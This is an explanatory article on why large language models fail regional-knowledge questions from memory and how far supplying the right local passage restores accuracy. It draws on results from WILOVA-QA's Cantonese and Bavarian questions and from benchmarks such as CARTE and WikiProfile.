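# Regional knowledge in large language models: answering from memory and answering from a supplied passage

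## What do closed-book and context-supplied tests measure?

A large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. One is parametric knowledge, the information stored during training in the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The other is the prompt, the text given to the model along with the question. Models often fail questions about regional knowledge, such as local history, places, people and customs, when they rely only on their weights, but they answer many of the same questions correctly when the prompt includes the relevant local text. Researchers therefore test models in both ways, and the two kinds of score measure different abilities.

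The Hiatamadl, a folk dance of Austria and Bavaria, provides an example. In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, in German where the name of the dance comes from. Given only the question, the model answered that the name came from the dialect spoken around Vienna and meant something like "here we dance". The name actually comes from a dance song, "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net" ("I don't like shepherd girls"), whose title appears in the introduction to the Bavarian-language Wikipedia article on the dance. When Pei and colleagues put that introduction in the prompt, the model named the song.

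The introduction to the German Wikipedia article describes the Hiatamadl as a popular Alpine folk dance but doesn't explain the origin of the name. With this text in the prompt, the model explained the name as "dance of the hill girls". This is slightly closer to the truth, since "Madl" does mean girl, but "Hiata" means shepherd, not hill. So the passage had to contain the answer, not just cover the right subject. With both introductions together, the model again named the song.

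### Three test conditions

The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from school exams. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) compares the open-book setting to an exam where students can search outside texts, and the closed-book setting to one where they must rely on what they have learned.

In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, so the score measures recall, the ability to produce a fact from memory when asked for it. A model may have encoded a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, and still fail to recall it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. A right answer is also imperfect evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, and some models have seen the questions before. Lewis and colleagues found in 2021 that the good closed-book results of T5, an early Google model, came mainly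 from memorised training questions.

In the supplied-passage condition, the experimenter gives the model a prompt that includes a text known to contain the answer, also called an oracle passage or gold passage. This removes the need to remember the fact or search for it. The model still has to find the relevant statement in the passage, understand the language it is written in and turn it into an answer, so the test measures reading.

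Some passages are easier to answer from than others. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a test of nanochat models, a family of small language models, on questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage. The models did better with SQuAD's own passage than with a passage from their training data that also contained the answer. The paper compares the training passage to a textbook and SQuAD's passage to an answer booklet. The training passages still multiplied average accuracy on SQuAD by 2.6 to 4.4, depending on model size, compared with answering from memory. Because the models had seen these passages in training, their closed-book failures are hard to blame on a lack of exposure.

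The third condition is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. The score measures search and reading together, so a wrong answer may mean that the search missed the right passage or that the model misread it. Counting how often the search finds the right passage helps to separate these cases, but Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, points out that this count covers only what reaches the model, not what the model does with it. Xia also tests another condition, in which the model has to pick out the needed evidence from other material in a long input.

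A model can be poor at answering from memory and good at answering from a supplied passage. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists, such as all the songs by one singer that received a certain nomination. It scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong items. From memory, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0, behind GPT-5.4 mini with 27.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 20.4. When the prompt included the Wikipedia page the question came from, Gemma scored 80.5, ahead of the other two, which scored 75.8 and 70.6. Closed-book scores would therefore have been the wrong basis for choosing among these three models for document work. ListQA is in English and 78% of its questions are centred on the United States, so it is evidence about memory and reading in general, not about regional facts.

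*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, makes a similar split, with separate tests for memory, search and faithfulness to a given document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with a search tool, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%. The tests use different questions, so the gaps between these scores don't measure how much search helped each model. Measuring what a passage adds requires giving the same model the same questions with and without the passage.

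### What counts as regional

Regional knowledge means facts that are well known in one country, region or language community and little known outside it. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. The researchers asked native speakers to write questions about facts that are common knowledge at home and largely unknown abroad, with a rough threshold of at least 10,000 people who would know the fact. They then removed questions about globally known facts and questions that were too obscure. Without the second filter, the test would fill up with trivia that local people could not answer either.

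Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, draw finer lines. They sort exam questions from 86 countries into four types:

- *Region-agnostic* questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics or physics.
- *Region-conditional* questions have an answer that changes with the place, such as the speed limit or the voting age.
- *Region-anchored* questions concern a particular place, but the answer is documented around the world. Major historical events are an example.
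- *Region-embedded* questions concern a particular place, and the answer appears mainly in local or specialised sources. Examples are folk practices, local dishes and minor historical figures.

Regional knowledge, as used above, is closest to the region-embedded type. Telling the last two types apart requires judging whether major English-language reference works reliably cover the fact. GPT-5.5 made that judgement for the whole benchmark and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample, so a fair number of questions may be in the wrong group.

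Two other categories overlap with regional knowledge, and authors often conflate them. A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this for a question about where the poet Dante was born by counting the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count has nothing to do with geography. A rare disease or a procedural rule of a lower court can be long-tail without belonging to any regional culture, and a singer whom every Czech knows may appear constantly in Czech text but make up a tiny part of a mostly English training set. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no agreed definition, and they use the term for rare entities, specialist expertise, low-resource languages and little-digitised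 cultural facts. That breadth suits a survey but is less helpful for explaining why a model failed, because a rare name and an unfamiliar language call for different remedies.

Knowledge written in a minority language also overlaps only partly with regional knowledge. Pei and colleagues built their questions from facts that appear in the introductions of Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia articles but not in those of the matching Mandarin or German ones. Only 49 of the 137 Cantonese articles and 35 of the 94 Bavarian articles concerned the region where people speak the language. The rest included articles on the Doppler effect, Japanese footballers and towns in Poland. Conversely, a great deal of regional knowledge is written in large languages. For example, knowing that a question is in Spanish is not enough to tell which country's traffic law applies.

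The origin of the name Hiatamadl probably belongs to all three categories, so it is a good illustration but a poor basis for explaining why a model fails.

### Context gain and recovery share

Let A_c be a model's closed-book accuracy on a set of questions, and A_s its accuracy on the same questions with a supplied passage, both in percent. Two measures describe the difference:

context gain = A_s − A_c

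recovery share = (A_s − A_c) / (100 − A_c)

Context gain is measured in percentage points. Recovery share divides that gain by the closed-book error rate, which gives the fraction of the lost accuracy that the passage restores. Richard Hake used the same ratio to compare 62 introductory physics courses, dividing the rise in each class's average test score by the largest possible rise.

Suppose a model correctly answers 20 of 100 questions about region A from memory and 80 with the passage. The context gain is 60 points. The model had 80 wrong answers from memory, so the recovery share is 60/80, or 75%. The table adds two more invented regions with 100 questions each.

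| Region | Closed-book (A_c) | With passage (A_s) | Context gain | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 75% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 75% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 50% |

Regions A and C end at the same accuracy, but the passage raised accuracy far more in A. Xia illustrates this with two systems that both score 0.60 with context, one starting from 0.10 and the other from 0.50. Context gain alone can also mislead. The gain in A is twice the gain in B, yet the passage corrected three quarters of the errors in both regions. The ListQA results show the same pattern. The source page raised Gemma 4 31B by 64.5 points and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by 50.1, from 34.6 to 84.7, but the recovery share is about 77% for both.

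Recovery share becomes unstable when the model already knows nearly everything. If its score rises from 98 to 99 out of 100, that one question gives a recovery share of 50%. Recovery share also measures only the net change. In region A, the model may have lost two of its 20 original right answers after seeing the passage and gained 62 new ones. The recovery share is still 75%, although the model corrected 62 of its 80 errors, or 77.5%.

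The same arithmetic works for a system that searches for itself. Suppose that RAG gets 50 of the 100 questions in region A right. Measured against a perfect score, it has recovered 30/80 of the loss, or 37.5%. Xia's own measure instead divides the 30 points gained by the 60 that the supplied passage made possible, which gives 50%. The two figures are consistent, because the supplied passage restores 75% of the loss and the search system achieves half of that. Xia warns that the supplied passage is a reference point, not a ceiling. A system that searches can sometimes score higher, because a short passage may leave out a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that a search would bring in. Xia's measure is also meaningless if the supplied passage does not raise the score.

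### Lost compared with what?

Recovery share counts every closed-book error as lost performance, which assumes that the model should have answered every question correctly. One could argue instead that the loss due to the questions being regional is only the gap between the model's closed-book score on them and its score on widely known facts.

Suppose the model in region A answers 75% of questions on widely known facts correctly from memory. On questions about the region, it scores 20% from memory and 80% with the passage. Compared with a perfect score, its score from memory is 80 points short, and the passage recovers 60 of them, so a quarter of the loss remains. Compared with its score on widely known facts, it is only 55 points short, and the passage recovers more than that. The first comparison leaves a substantial reading problem to solve, while the second suggests that the regional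 deficit has gone.

The second reading is a little too generous, because it compares answers given with a passage to answers given without one. If the widely known questions get passages too, and accuracy on them rises from 75% to 95%, the gap between the two sets shrinks from 55 points to 15 but does not disappear. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) makes this kind of comparison. It tests models on questions about companies from 15 stock indices around the world, with and without a correct passage, and checks whether accuracy converges across markets as well as whether it rises.

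The size of a model's shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. In INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-5.5 answered 72.5% of region-embedded questions correctly when asked in the original language. That is 27.5 points below a perfect score, 13.6 points below its 86.1% on region-anchored questions, which cover widely documented facts about particular places, and 6.2 points below its 78.7% on region-agnostic questions.

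In that last comparison, GPT-5.5 did worse on questions with no regional content than on widely documented regional facts, probably because the region-agnostic group includes mathematics and science, where a model can fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, point out that two pools of questions may differ in difficulty, so a difference in raw accuracy between them need not reflect a difference in knowledge. They use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each language model. Context gain avoids this problem when the same questions appear with and without the passage. Any claim that regional facts are harder than widely known ones needs either matched questions or a correction of this kind.

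## Why do language models fail to recall regional facts unaided?

How often a model fails on regional questions depends on the model and the region. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for France. They collected French documents from open institutional archives and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from them about the 13 regions of European France, including Corsica. The questions cover subjects from farming and transport to dialect and local history. Volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 89% of those correct. Claude Opus 5 then used the volunteers' verdicts to screen the rest. The final set has 3,132 questions, each with one right answer, three plausible wrong ones and "I don't know", which counts as a mistake.

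The researchers tested 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The best, the French model Luciole-23B, scored 75.6%. Models that run on their developers' servers did better. GLM-5.3 scored about 85% and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 95%, although Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. On the hard questions, Luciole-23B scored 37% and GLM-5.3 69%. Luciole's score was low partly because a question was generally classed as hard if fewer than 40% of the open-weight models got it right.

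Luciole-23B answered 89% of the questions about France as a whole and 81% of those about Île-de-France, the region around Paris, but only 65% of those about Centre-Val de Loire, the region around Orléans and Tours. French, European and general multilingual models all did well and badly on much the same regions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues infer that this pattern reflects how well the training text covers each region. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if the questions about some regions were harder. The supply of source documents was also uneven across regions.

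In a second benchmark, place matters less than one might expect. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 French questions that people wrote for quiz nights and quiz websites. Of these, 3,300 also exist in five other European languages. The models averaged 53% on the French set, with four options per question. They did best on history and geography, while 18 of the 30 scored below 50% on music, films, celebrities and news.

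Models from European developers averaged 57% on questions about Africa and 52% on questions about Europe. Mosolova and Seddah partly attribute this to the choice of topics. Many of the African questions concern ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and largely forgotten comedians. All 30 models picked the right diameter for the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in southern India. Only four identified what is on the pin that a market trader gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. An encyclopedic fact about a distant place can therefore be easier for models than a detail from a worldwide bestseller, which supports the distinction drawn earlier between region-anchored and region-embedded questions.

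Mosolova and Seddah also gave five French speakers questions on the six topics where the models did worst. The people scored higher than the models, and their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, even on beginner questions. Five people is a very small sample, but the results suggest that the models lacked basic knowledge of unfamiliar topics as well as the obscure details.

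More text about a place does not always help a model answer questions about it. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie*, tested models on more than 12,000 question-answer pairs from census data, local news and social media. On local news, the models represented cities better than rural areas. On social media, they represented rural areas better, because they struggled with the slang and complicated conversations of dense urban areas. Gao and Thebault-Spieker describe rural places as suffering from a "poverty of data" and well-documented cities from a "poverty of precision". The models also reasoned poorly about numbers in the census questions, so a wrong answer about a town's statistics need not mean that the model lacks local knowledge.

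### Little text, and much of it duplicated

The simplest explanation for a failed answer is that the model saw almost no text containing the answer during training. Cantonese and Bavarian each have more than ten million speakers, but their Wikipedias are small compared with the Mandarin and German ones. Pei and colleagues' search for usable pages shows that page counts also overstate how much local information these Wikipedias contain. The researchers matched each local page with the Mandarin or German page on the same subject and kept only pairs in which the local page had a longer introduction and was longer overall. Only about 5% of the Cantonese pairs and 4% of the Bavarian pairs met both conditions.

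| | Cantonese and Mandarin | Bavarian and German |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the local-variety Wikipedia | 146,000 | 27,000 |
| Pages in the standard-language Wikipedia | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| Page pairs inspected | 229 | 497 |
| Local page almost a direct translation | 27% | 53% |
| Local page with distinct content for questions | 60% | 19% |

Most of the other pairs were unusable for technical reasons, such as a page without an introduction. Over half of the Bavarian pages most likely to add something to the German ones were close to translations. Training a model on the whole Bavarian Wikipedia would repeat many facts from the German pages in Bavarian spelling and add comparatively few new ones.

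Wikipedia is only one source of training text, however. Pei and colleagues checked that a fact was missing from the paired Mandarin or German page, but they caution that it may still appear on another page, elsewhere on the web or in a third language. The page counts make it likely that regional facts are scarce in training text, but they cannot show that a model never saw a particular fact.

Adding more text in the national language may not solve the problem either. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues set aside 220 of their questions on regional vocabulary and usage within French. On these, models trained mainly on French had no systematic advantage over general multilingual models of similar size. The best score without worked examples, 78.6%, came from Mistral-Nemo, a multilingual model half the size of Luciole-23B, which scored 77.3%. The researchers suggest that regional varieties of French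 are as scarce in French-centred training text as in multilingual text. They inferred this from the scores and did not count how often the regional words occur.

### Too rare to learn

A fact may also appear in the training text too few times for the model to learn it. This was the leading explanation in 2022, and two studies from that year did much to establish it. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was related to how many training documents they found mentioning both the question's subject and its answer. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but the team estimated that existing models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the document count.

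Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used popularity to measure how rare a fact is. They turned entries from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, into questions and rated each one by popularity. They then studied systems that decide for each question whether to look something up or rely on the model's memory. Later researchers usually took such results to mean that a model of a given size has limited capacity and cannot store all the rare facts it reads.

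How training works explains why rarity should matter. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that the next word in each piece of text becomes slightly more probable. Badhe and colleagues, in their survey, describe the consequence for a fact f that makes up a share p(f) of the training text:

expected adjustment due to f ∝ p(f)

Each document that contains a fact pushes a model's weights in a consistent direction during training. A village song that appears in three documents gets only three of these pushes, compared with a million for a national anthem that appears in a million documents, and the adjustments for everything else may then overwrite the result. Training also rewards probable guesses, which makes the problem worse. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France. A model lowers its average error by predicting that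 such a person was a peasant, and learning who one particular person was reduces that error very little.

Unusual names are also harder to learn because models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual method of choosing tokens gives each common English word its own token but splits rare names and words from small languages into many pieces, so the model has to learn a long sequence of fragments instead of a single unit. The survey collects these mechanisms from separate studies to explain why rare regional names are at a disadvantage, but it does not estimate how much each one contributes or how large the disadvantage is.

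Testing the effect of exposure directly requires knowing what a model has read, which most developers keep secret. Gu, Jedidi and Lin built *NanoKnow* around the nanochat models because anyone can search their training text, about 97 million educational web documents. For each question from two existing datasets, they used a keyword search to fetch the 100 best-matching documents and kept those that contained the answer as a string of text. A language model then checked whether the surrounding words answered the question, to rule out coincidental matches. For a question about who had won the college women's basketball title, one document mentioned South Carolina only as a team that had beaten the Wildcats in October. Answers to 66% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and to 71% of those in SQuAD passed both checks.

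From memory, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions whose answers were in its training text, and to 0.8% of the others. On SQuAD the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. In the larger nanochat models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than 50 documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost nothing right at any frequency, which suggests that very small models cannot make use of repetition.

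These models could rarely answer a question unless they had read the answer, but having read it was far from enough. The 1.9-billion-parameter model failed on about four in five questions whose answers it had certainly seen. The nanochat models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model would presumably retain more from the same text.

Exposure also made a difference when the model had a passage to read. Given SQuAD's own passage, the same model answered 73.6% of the questions with seen answers and 68.8% of those with unseen answers, according to an LLM judge, which marks answers against a reference. Gu, Jedidi and Lin conclude that stored and supplied knowledge complement each other. The questions with seen answers may also be easier, since they tend to concern things many people write about. If the researchers are right, a model unfamiliar with a region would score a few points lower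 even when given the correct passage.

### Stored but out of reach

A nanochat model that gets a question wrong after seeing the answer in training may have failed to encode the answer or may be unable to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark that distinguishes failures of encoding (the empty shelves) from failures of recall (the lost keys). The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights and training text are secret.

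The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, each linking two things named in the text. One example comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Gemini wrote questions about each fact and used web searches to discard those with more than one possible answer. After a manual check of the most suspicious cases, 2,150 facts remained.

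The encoding test roughly imitates the conditions in which the model was first trained on the fact. The model receives the article's text from the beginning up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In another version, the text stops a little earlier and is followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The text averages a little over 100 words and never contains the answer. The researchers switched off thinking, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer, to make it harder for the model to work out the answer from other facts.

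In the recall test, the model gets four short questions without the article or any other context. Two ask who the bassist was, one in formal wording and one in conversational wording. The other two name Paterson and Friends Again and ask for the band.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. Partial and ungradable answers did not count. A model passed a question if more than half of the remaining answers were right, so five right and two wrong is a pass (5/7, or 71%). Two rules then turn passes into a verdict on each fact:

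- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests with the article's text.
- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of the short questions.

The test for encoding is deliberately looser than the test for knowledge. One success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, whereas reliable knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. This difference also widens the measured gap between encoding and recall. A model that always names a band's bassist but never names the band when given the bassist does not know the fact under these rules, although many users would only ever ask about the bassist. GPT-5, released in 2025, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the order was reversed. The failure rate on encoded facts for questions in the article's order is therefore about 17%, well below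 the headline failure rates, which cover all four questions.

Models might also pass the encoding test by guessing from the article's text, although Calderon and colleagues chose answers that are hard to guess. The weakest model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, received the same text and still failed to show encoding for 85% of the facts. A small model evidently cannot guess most of the answers from the text, though a large one may be better at guessing.

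The researchers tested 13 models, all released in 2025. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Smaller models often had not encoded the facts at all. As the Gemma 3 models grew from one billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, and a growing share of their errors came from facts they had encoded but could not recall. Extra size mainly helped these models store more facts.

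To study rare facts, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

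Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and recalled without thinking, which is 84% for the popular pages and 60% for the rare ones. The share for rare pages would be only 63% if the model had encoded their facts as often as the popular ones, but 80% if it had recalled them as often. This model's difficulty with rare facts is therefore mostly in recall, which changes how the 2022 results apply to the strongest models. Capacity may still explain why small models fail.

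Calderon and colleagues think that recall stays tied to the conditions in which the model learned the fact. The reverse questions support this idea. Most models were worse at naming the band from the bassist than the bassist from the band, but when the researchers offered four possible answers, the disadvantage disappeared or reversed. The models could recognise the link in both directions but had trouble producing it in one. Wording, however, made no significant difference.

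The French results above come from CARTE and the quiz questions, which are both multiple-choice. For the open-weight models, the researchers took the option with the highest probability as the answer, so the models did not have to write one. Such a test measures recognition, and a model that recognises a local dish among four names may be unable to name it without the options. The scores therefore probably understate how often the same models would fail in conversation.

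Some of the difficulty may also arise after a model's main training. Badhe and colleagues describe how later training, which rewards helpful and safe answers, can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. They also point out that many programs discard the least probable candidates for each next word before choosing at random from the rest, and a correct but rare name can be among those discarded.

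### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovers a large share of the facts that models cannot recall directly. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. With thinking, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts. Thinking helped most with rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for facts from little-viewed pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones.

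Thinking helps models recall facts even when a question, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, requires no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations and favour the one in which thinking helps the model reach a fact that it has already stored. Another is that thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. In that case the models would not become more consistent, but the ones trained to think gave the right answer more reliably. Thinking might also let a model derive the answer from other facts. This is harder to rule out, although the small gains on facts that the model had not encoded count against it. By contrast, when the researchers merely instructed Gemma 3 to think step by step, it was more likely to give at least one right answer but became less consistent, which fits the explanation based on luck.

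In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking lets models recall correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. Part of the benefit comes from the model writing down related facts, which makes it more likely to recall the answer. In the case of Oasis, a model might first recall the band's early years in Manchester and then the name of the club. When a model invents one of these intermediate facts, the final answer is more likely to be wrong, and the researchers improved accuracy by favouring lines of thought whose factual statements were true. This is a danger for regional questions, because a model that knows little about a place has few true facts to start from.

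Current models may not yet make full use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and search questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Without the instruction, the models did not do their best reasoning to recall facts. They do not need it in mathematics and programming, where developers mostly train such models to reason. The researchers then showed that rewarding correct answers to factual questions during training can teach a model to search its memory better.

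In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 10% to 20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking. A developer who turns thinking off to save time or money loses access to those facts. A closed-book score for a recent model is therefore of little use unless the thinking setting is reported with it.

### Missing fact or missing cue

How a passage helps depends on why the model failed to recall the fact. If the model never stored the fact, it can answer only if the passage contains it. If the model stored the fact but cannot retrieve it, the passage may work as a cue. The encoding test demonstrates cueing. The article's text does not contain the answer, yet GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models complete it correctly for nearly every fact, including many that they cannot recall from a short question.

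A rise in accuracy after adding a passage does not prove that the model lacked the fact, because the passage may have cued the model to recall it. Researchers can test for this by supplying passages about the right subject that lack the answer. If accuracy still rises, the passages are acting as cues.

The WikiProfile results do not show that the strongest models already hold most regional facts and need only help recalling them. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia in general, chose them partly because models were likely to have learned them, and warn that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of text. Even a little-viewed Wikipedia article is more prominent than a parish newsletter or a Bavarian page with no full German equivalent. Other websites often copy or paraphrase Wikipedia, so its facts may appear many times in a model's training data. The 95% figure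 is best taken as an upper limit for regional knowledge in those models.

The figure is also the wrong one to use for most of the models in the regional benchmarks, which are largely open-weight and of modest size. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had failed to encode 23% of even the general Wikipedia facts. On CARTE, accuracy among the open-weight models rose by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This would be expected if smaller models have encoded fewer facts, though larger models are also better at eliminating wrong options.

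On the Hiatamadl question, Qwen2.5-72B named the right song only when the prompt included the Bavarian introduction. Because the introduction contains the answer, this result doesn't show whether the model had never learned the fact or had learned it but couldn't recall it unaided. An encoding test would cut the Bavarian text off just before the name of the song and ask the model to continue. If the model produced "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net", the fact would be in its weights. Calderon and colleagues built their pipeline so that others could apply it to different collections of text, and they put the cost of testing one leading model at about $500. Applying it to Cantonese or Bavarian pages would show how much of the regional gap comes from facts that models never learned.

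## How much accuracy returns when the right local passage is supplied?

The Hiatamadl question comes from WILOVA-QA, a set of 472 questions that Pei and colleagues built from facts found in local Wikipedia introductions but missing from the standard-language ones. The set has 294 questions for the Cantonese-Mandarin pair and 178 for the Bavarian-German pair. Qwen2.5-72B answered 48 of the Cantonese questions correctly from memory and 259 with the Cantonese introduction in the prompt.

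### How the researchers built the questions

Pei and colleagues matched pages across the two editions and found counterparts for about 111,600 Cantonese articles (76% of that Wikipedia) and about 24,600 Bavarian articles (90%). This step dropped every local article without a counterpart, and those may include articles on the most local subjects. The researchers then kept only pairs in which the local page was longer, about 6,200 Cantonese and 1,000 Bavarian, and inspected only some of these to find the articles they used.

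Two master's students in computational linguistics wrote the questions, one fluent in Cantonese and Mandarin and the other in Bavarian and German. For each pair of introductions, they looked for two or three facts that only the local one contained. For each fact, they wrote a question in the standard language, marked the answer in the local text, and gave the answer in both languages. Every question had to make sense on its own and have a short answer, and the students avoided asking for dates too often. Two coordinators, native speakers of Mandarin and German, then checked the questions and answers and rewrote only a few.

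One article is about Nanxi, an early form of Chinese opera. According to its Cantonese introduction, Nanxi was found on the southeast coast of China from the twelfth to the fourteenth century, and old Chinese drama is one of the world's three great ancient theatre systems, along with ancient Greek and Indian drama. The Mandarin introduction includes only the fact that Nanxi was popular in southern China under the Yuan dynasty. The student therefore asked where Nanxi was popular from the twelfth to the fourteenth century and which two traditions rank beside Chinese drama.

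### Results for six models

The researchers tested six open-weight models, two sizes from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025. Each model answered every question four times: with no introduction, with the standard-language introduction, with the local introduction, and with both. The prompt presented each introduction as relevant information, whether or not it contained the answer. One of the six models, gpt-oss-20b, also judged the answers by comparing them with the students' own.

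The two tables show the percentage of answers that the judge accepted. The last column is the recovery share for the local introduction, calculated from the first and third score columns.

| Cantonese-Mandarin, 294 questions | Question alone | With Mandarin introduction | With Cantonese introduction | With both | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 9.5 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 67% |
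| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.6 | 18.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2 | 13.6 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.3 | 20.7 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.6 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.4 | 32.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 87% |

| Bavarian-German, 178 questions | Question alone | With German introduction | With Bavarian introduction | With both | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
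| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2 | 18.5 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2 | 25.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 11.8 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17.4 | 20.2 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5 | 25.3 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 66% |

Every model answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly from memory, but most of them correctly when given the local introduction. The Cantonese introductions restored between two thirds and seven eighths of the lost accuracy. The Bavarian ones restored less, and Pei and colleagues suspect that the models extract information less well from Bavarian. Translating the Cantonese introductions into Mandarin changed the judged accuracy by at most about three points.

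Model size affected reading less than one might expect. Qwen2.5 7B recovered 80% of the loss on the Cantonese questions, compared with 86% for Qwen2.5 72B, but it fell 21 points behind on the Bavarian questions. Closed-book accuracy was again a poor predictor of accuracy with the passage. Llama 3.1 70B had the best closed-book score on the Bavarian questions, but Qwen2.5 72B overtook it once both had the passage.

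The standard-language introductions added little accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons, where the change ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of about five. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on the Cantonese questions, which went from 60 right answers to 96 even though the text it was given did not state the answers. A capable model can sometimes work out an answer from such a text. For example, the Mandarin introduction to Nanxi gives "Wenzhou Nanxi" as another name, and a model that knows that Wenzhou is a port on the southeast coast has most of the information it needs to answer.

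In all twelve comparisons, the models scored lower with both introductions than with the local one alone, by between half a point and four and a half points. Each difference is small, but because they are so consistent, the extra text probably did reduce accuracy a little.

### When the passage lacks the answer

WILOVA-QA includes a second set of questions that helps show whether a passage supplies the answer or only cues the model to recall it. The students skimmed each pair of full articles for a fact that appeared in the body of the local article, outside the part they had already used, and nowhere in the standard-language article. They found 80 such facts in Cantonese articles and 46 in Bavarian ones. The models then answered these questions when given the same introductions as before, which were about the right subject but lacked the answer.

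| Average of the six models | Question alone | With local introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese, answer in the introduction | 14.3% | 83.7% |
| Cantonese, answer only in the rest of the article | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| Bavarian, answer in the introduction | 19.1% | 70.7% |
| Bavarian, answer only in the rest of the article | 9.4% | 9.4% |

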